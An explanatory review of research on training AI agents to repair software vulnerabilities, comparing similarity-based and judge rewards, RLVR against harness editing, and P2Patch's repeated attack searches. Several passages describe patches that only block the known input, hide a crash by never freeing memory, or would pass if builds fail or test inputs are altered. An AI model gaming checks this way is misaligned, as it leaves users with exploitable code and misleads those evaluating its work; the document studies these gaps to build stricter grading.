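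The judge can ignore differences in spacing, comments and variable names that would lower a text score. But it is also given only the code, so it has to predict whether the patch works. Yang and colleagues avoided judges of this kind because even leading models often can't tell a vulnerable function from its repaired version. Showing the judge the reference fix makes its task easier but also makes its answer depend on that fix. The similarity bonus also favors the reference fix, since a correct patch gets a higher reward if it looks like the developers' version.

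Wen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct-1M, the same model that served as the judge. They first fine-tuned it on reasoning that OpenAI's o3 had written about known vulnerabilities, along with programming contest problems. PrimeVul supplied 3,789 training examples.

Reinforcement learning then had two stages. In the easy stage, the model chose the correct fix from several options and also wrote out the code. The wrong options came from the model's own earlier answers, so they were often close to correct. In the hard stage, it wrote the fix without any options. The prompt marked the lines that needed replacing, so the model didn't have to find the flaw.

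The table shows how often at least one of ten answers exactly matched the reference fix.

| Training | PrimeVul | SVEN |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.89% | 11.41% |
| Supervised, on the fixes alone | 13.56% | 30.35% |
| Supervised, with reasoning and contest problems | 22.30% | 37.23% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 23.67% | 38.59% |
| Supervised with reasoning, then reinforcement learning | 24.83% | 39.13% |
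| The same, with fixed rules in place of the judge | 23.22% | 38.86% |

Reinforcement learning more than doubled the PrimeVul score when it was the only training, but added just 2.5 percentage points after supervised training with reasoning. The judge contributed even less, as replacing it with fixed rules lowered matches from 108 to 101 on PrimeVul and from 144 to 143 on SVEN.

An exact match is a strict test, but it can reward familiarity with a project's style. Yang and colleagues found that exact matches for earlier repair models fell by almost 90% when no project appeared in both the training and test data. PrimeVul divides its examples by date, so some of Vul-R2's matches may come from projects it saw in training. This could partly explain why Vul-R2 matched about a quarter of PrimeVul's fixes, while every model in the SeCuRepair study matched fewer than 5%.

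### The case against rewarding resemblance

Even if the verifier compares only the changed lines, a wrong limit can look very similar to the right one, and a correct repair in a different place can score badly.

The reference fix may also be incomplete. *P2PATCH* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet et al., 2026) describes a Java library whose developers fixed a flaw in 2016. Their fix stopped the reported attack but left a closely related one possible for more than nine years. A model that copied this fix would get the highest possible similarity score, while one that also blocked the related attack would score lower.

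The best argument for these rewards is that a model may learn more from a weak signal on thousands of examples than from a strong signal on a hundred. The SeCuRepair and Vul-R2 results don't settle this, because neither team ran the patches. A direct comparison would require training the same model with each kind of reward and testing both versions on vulnerabilities with working builds.

### Grading patches by running them

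In *Reinforcement Building*, Lbath, Delaitre and colleagues (2026) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and Grenoble Alpes University trained agents to repair vulnerabilities that can be reproduced by running the code. Each task gives an agent the vulnerable project, a way to build it and a proof-of-vulnerability input. An automated check accepts the patch if the project builds and the input no longer triggers the flaw. Some benchmarks also run the project's tests.

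The team used 153 training vulnerabilities from 59 projects, none of which appear in the three evaluation benchmarks. It compared two main ways of learning from them. The first was RLVR, using GRPO with a reward of 1 for an accepted patch and 0 otherwise. The second kept the model's weights fixed and changed the tools and instructions in its harness.

The team calls the harness method Reinforcement Building. In each round, the agent tries to repair 24 vulnerabilities, twice each. Claude Opus 5.5 reads the full record of every attempt, the grading results and the developers' fixes, then proposes two sets of changes to the harness. The system tries both sets on separate vulnerabilities and keeps the better one only if statistical tests support an improvement. It rejected the proposals in 17 of 22 rounds for the two Gemma models.

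| Model and method | SEC-bench | CyberGym-E2E | PatchBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B, basic harness | 45.5% | 40.2% | 5.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B, RLVR | 57.5% | 53.7% | 17.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B, improved harness | 77.7% | 70.7% | 18.5% |
| Gemma-4-E4B, basic harness | 4.8% | 4.9% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-4-E4B, RLVR | 4.5% | 2.4% | 1.9% |
| Gemma-4-E4B, improved harness | 40.8% | 17.1% | 10.4% |

RLVR clearly helped the larger model. The PatchBench gain is less certain than it looks, because it amounts to about six tasks out of only 53. The improved harness did much better than RLVR on SEC-bench, which has 200 tasks, but its lead on PatchBench is less than one task.

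RLVR did not help the smaller model, even after 3,584 training attempts. Almost every attempt earned a reward of 0, so GRPO rarely had a success to compare with the failures.

### Checks against patches that hide the flaw

A patch can make the known input harmless without repairing the flaw behind it. While building the harness, Lbath and colleagues therefore required a patch to pass three more checks. The repaired program must not crash on variants of the known input that crashed the vulnerable program, a leak detector must find no memory leaks, and the program must still process the project's collection of sample inputs without errors.

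The variants catch patches that block one particular input. If a program crashes because it uses memory after releasing it, a patch could stop the crash by never releasing the memory. The leak check can catch this, because the program would then use more and more memory. The sample inputs help detect patches that break normal use, although running without an error doesn't show that the output is right.

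These checks applied to the harness method, while RLVR used the benchmarks' plain pass-or-fail result. So the comparison doesn't show how RLVR would do with a stricter reward. The stricter grading probably doesn't explain the harness's lead, because the final evaluation used the benchmarks' own checks for both methods. For the same reason, the reported success rates may include patches that stop only the known input.

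### Why changing the harness worked better

With the basic harness, Gemma-4-31B often failed before submitting a patch. In 45% of its SEC-bench attempts, it ran out of steps or time, usually because it kept repeating the same command. In one attempt, it found the relevant code within a few steps but then printed the same passages 133 times in a row and never edited a file.

The improved harness interrupts the agent after three repeated commands and lets it start again with a note about what it has learned. It also has a more reliable editing tool and requires the agent to write down its current hypothesis before each command. With these changes, unfinished attempts fell to 0.5%, compared with 35% after RLVR and 30% after a direct edit to the model's weights aimed at the same loops.

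The smaller model had the opposite problem and stopped too early. It also sometimes edited the code and then tested the old version without rebuilding the program. Its new harness includes a tool that rebuilds the program and runs the known input in one step, and the instructions forbid the agent to finish until that tool reports success.

These cases help explain why the harness method learned faster than RLVR. A reward of 0 doesn't show whether an attempt failed because of a loop, a broken edit or a wrong diagnosis. Claude could read the record and identify the cause, so the harness method could learn from a task even if every attempt at it failed. With the harness method, the larger model reached 77.7% on SEC-bench after 190 training attempts. RLVR needed 1,408 attempts to reach the same level. The 57.5% in the table is RLVR's score after 384 attempts.

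Unlike RLVR, the harness method also had help from Claude, a much stronger model than either Gemma, and access to the developers' fixes. When Gemma-4-31B had to improve its own harness, the gain was only 6.5 points. The fixes seem to have mattered less. In shorter builds without them, the smaller model still reached 20.2% on SEC-bench, close to the 23.0% it had reached after the first successful round with them.

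The results therefore support fixing an agent's tools and instructions first when those cause most of its failures. RLVR ran only with the basic harness and might have gained more from a better one, so the results don't show that training the weights is pointless.

### Patches that stop one attack but not another

P2Patch measures how often a patch blocks the known input but leaves the flaw exploitable by a different input. Iranmanesh and colleagues tested it on 101 known vulnerabilities in Java, C and C++ programs, without training a model. One agent creates a proof-of-vulnerability input, and another repairs the program until that input no longer works. The first agent then looks for a different input that exploits the same flaw in the repaired program. If it finds one, the repair agent has to block that too. This continues for up to four rounds.

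In 41 of the 101 runs, the attacking agent got past a patch that had already blocked the original input. A reward based only on that input would have given all 41 patches the maximum score. The main experiment used Claude Haiku 4.5, and the rate ranged from 31% to 47% across four models from different companies. The 41% may be somewhat too high as a measure of distinct attacks, because the system confirmed that each new input worked but not that it differed meaningfully from earlier ones.

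The team judged the final patches with other inputs, which it wrote by hand and kept from the agents. Of these, 324 exploit the original program but not the officially repaired one. Another 66, covering 40 of the vulnerabilities, still exploit the program after the official fix. The table shows the average share of inputs that each method's patches blocked, counting a missing or rejected patch as 0.

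| Repair method | Inputs that the official fix blocks | Inputs that the official fix misses |
|---|---|---|
| One repair from a description of the flaw | 78.1% | 42.1% |
| Repair until a known input no longer works | 80.9% | 47.1% |
| Repair with repeated searches for new attacks | 84.7% | 62.5% |

Requiring the patch to stop a known input produced only small increases, neither of them statistically significant. The repeated searches produced larger gains, significant for both groups of inputs. Blocking one known attack is therefore weak evidence that a patch blocks the others, though it is still a useful minimum requirement. The searches also raised the average cost per vulnerability from $0.45 for a single repair to $2.09.

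Patches from other repair systems had similar gaps. LoopRepair produced patches for 30 of 40 vulnerabilities, and each patch passed LoopRepair's own check, which used a single crashing input. Iranmanesh and colleagues then ran their hidden inputs on the 39 vulnerabilities they could measure, and only 10 patches blocked every input that the developers' official fix blocks.

Any of these checks could wrongly count a failed build or a test timeout as a successful repair, because the known input does not trigger the flaw in either case. P2Patch records such results as inconclusive and gives the patch no credit for them. It also prevents the repair agent from changing or deleting the inputs used to test its patch.

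The hidden inputs are only a sample of the possible attacks, so a patch can block all of these inputs and still have gaps that nobody thought to test. Some official fixes had such gaps for years, and developers later closed 14 that the team had identified, in one case nine and a half years after the original repair.
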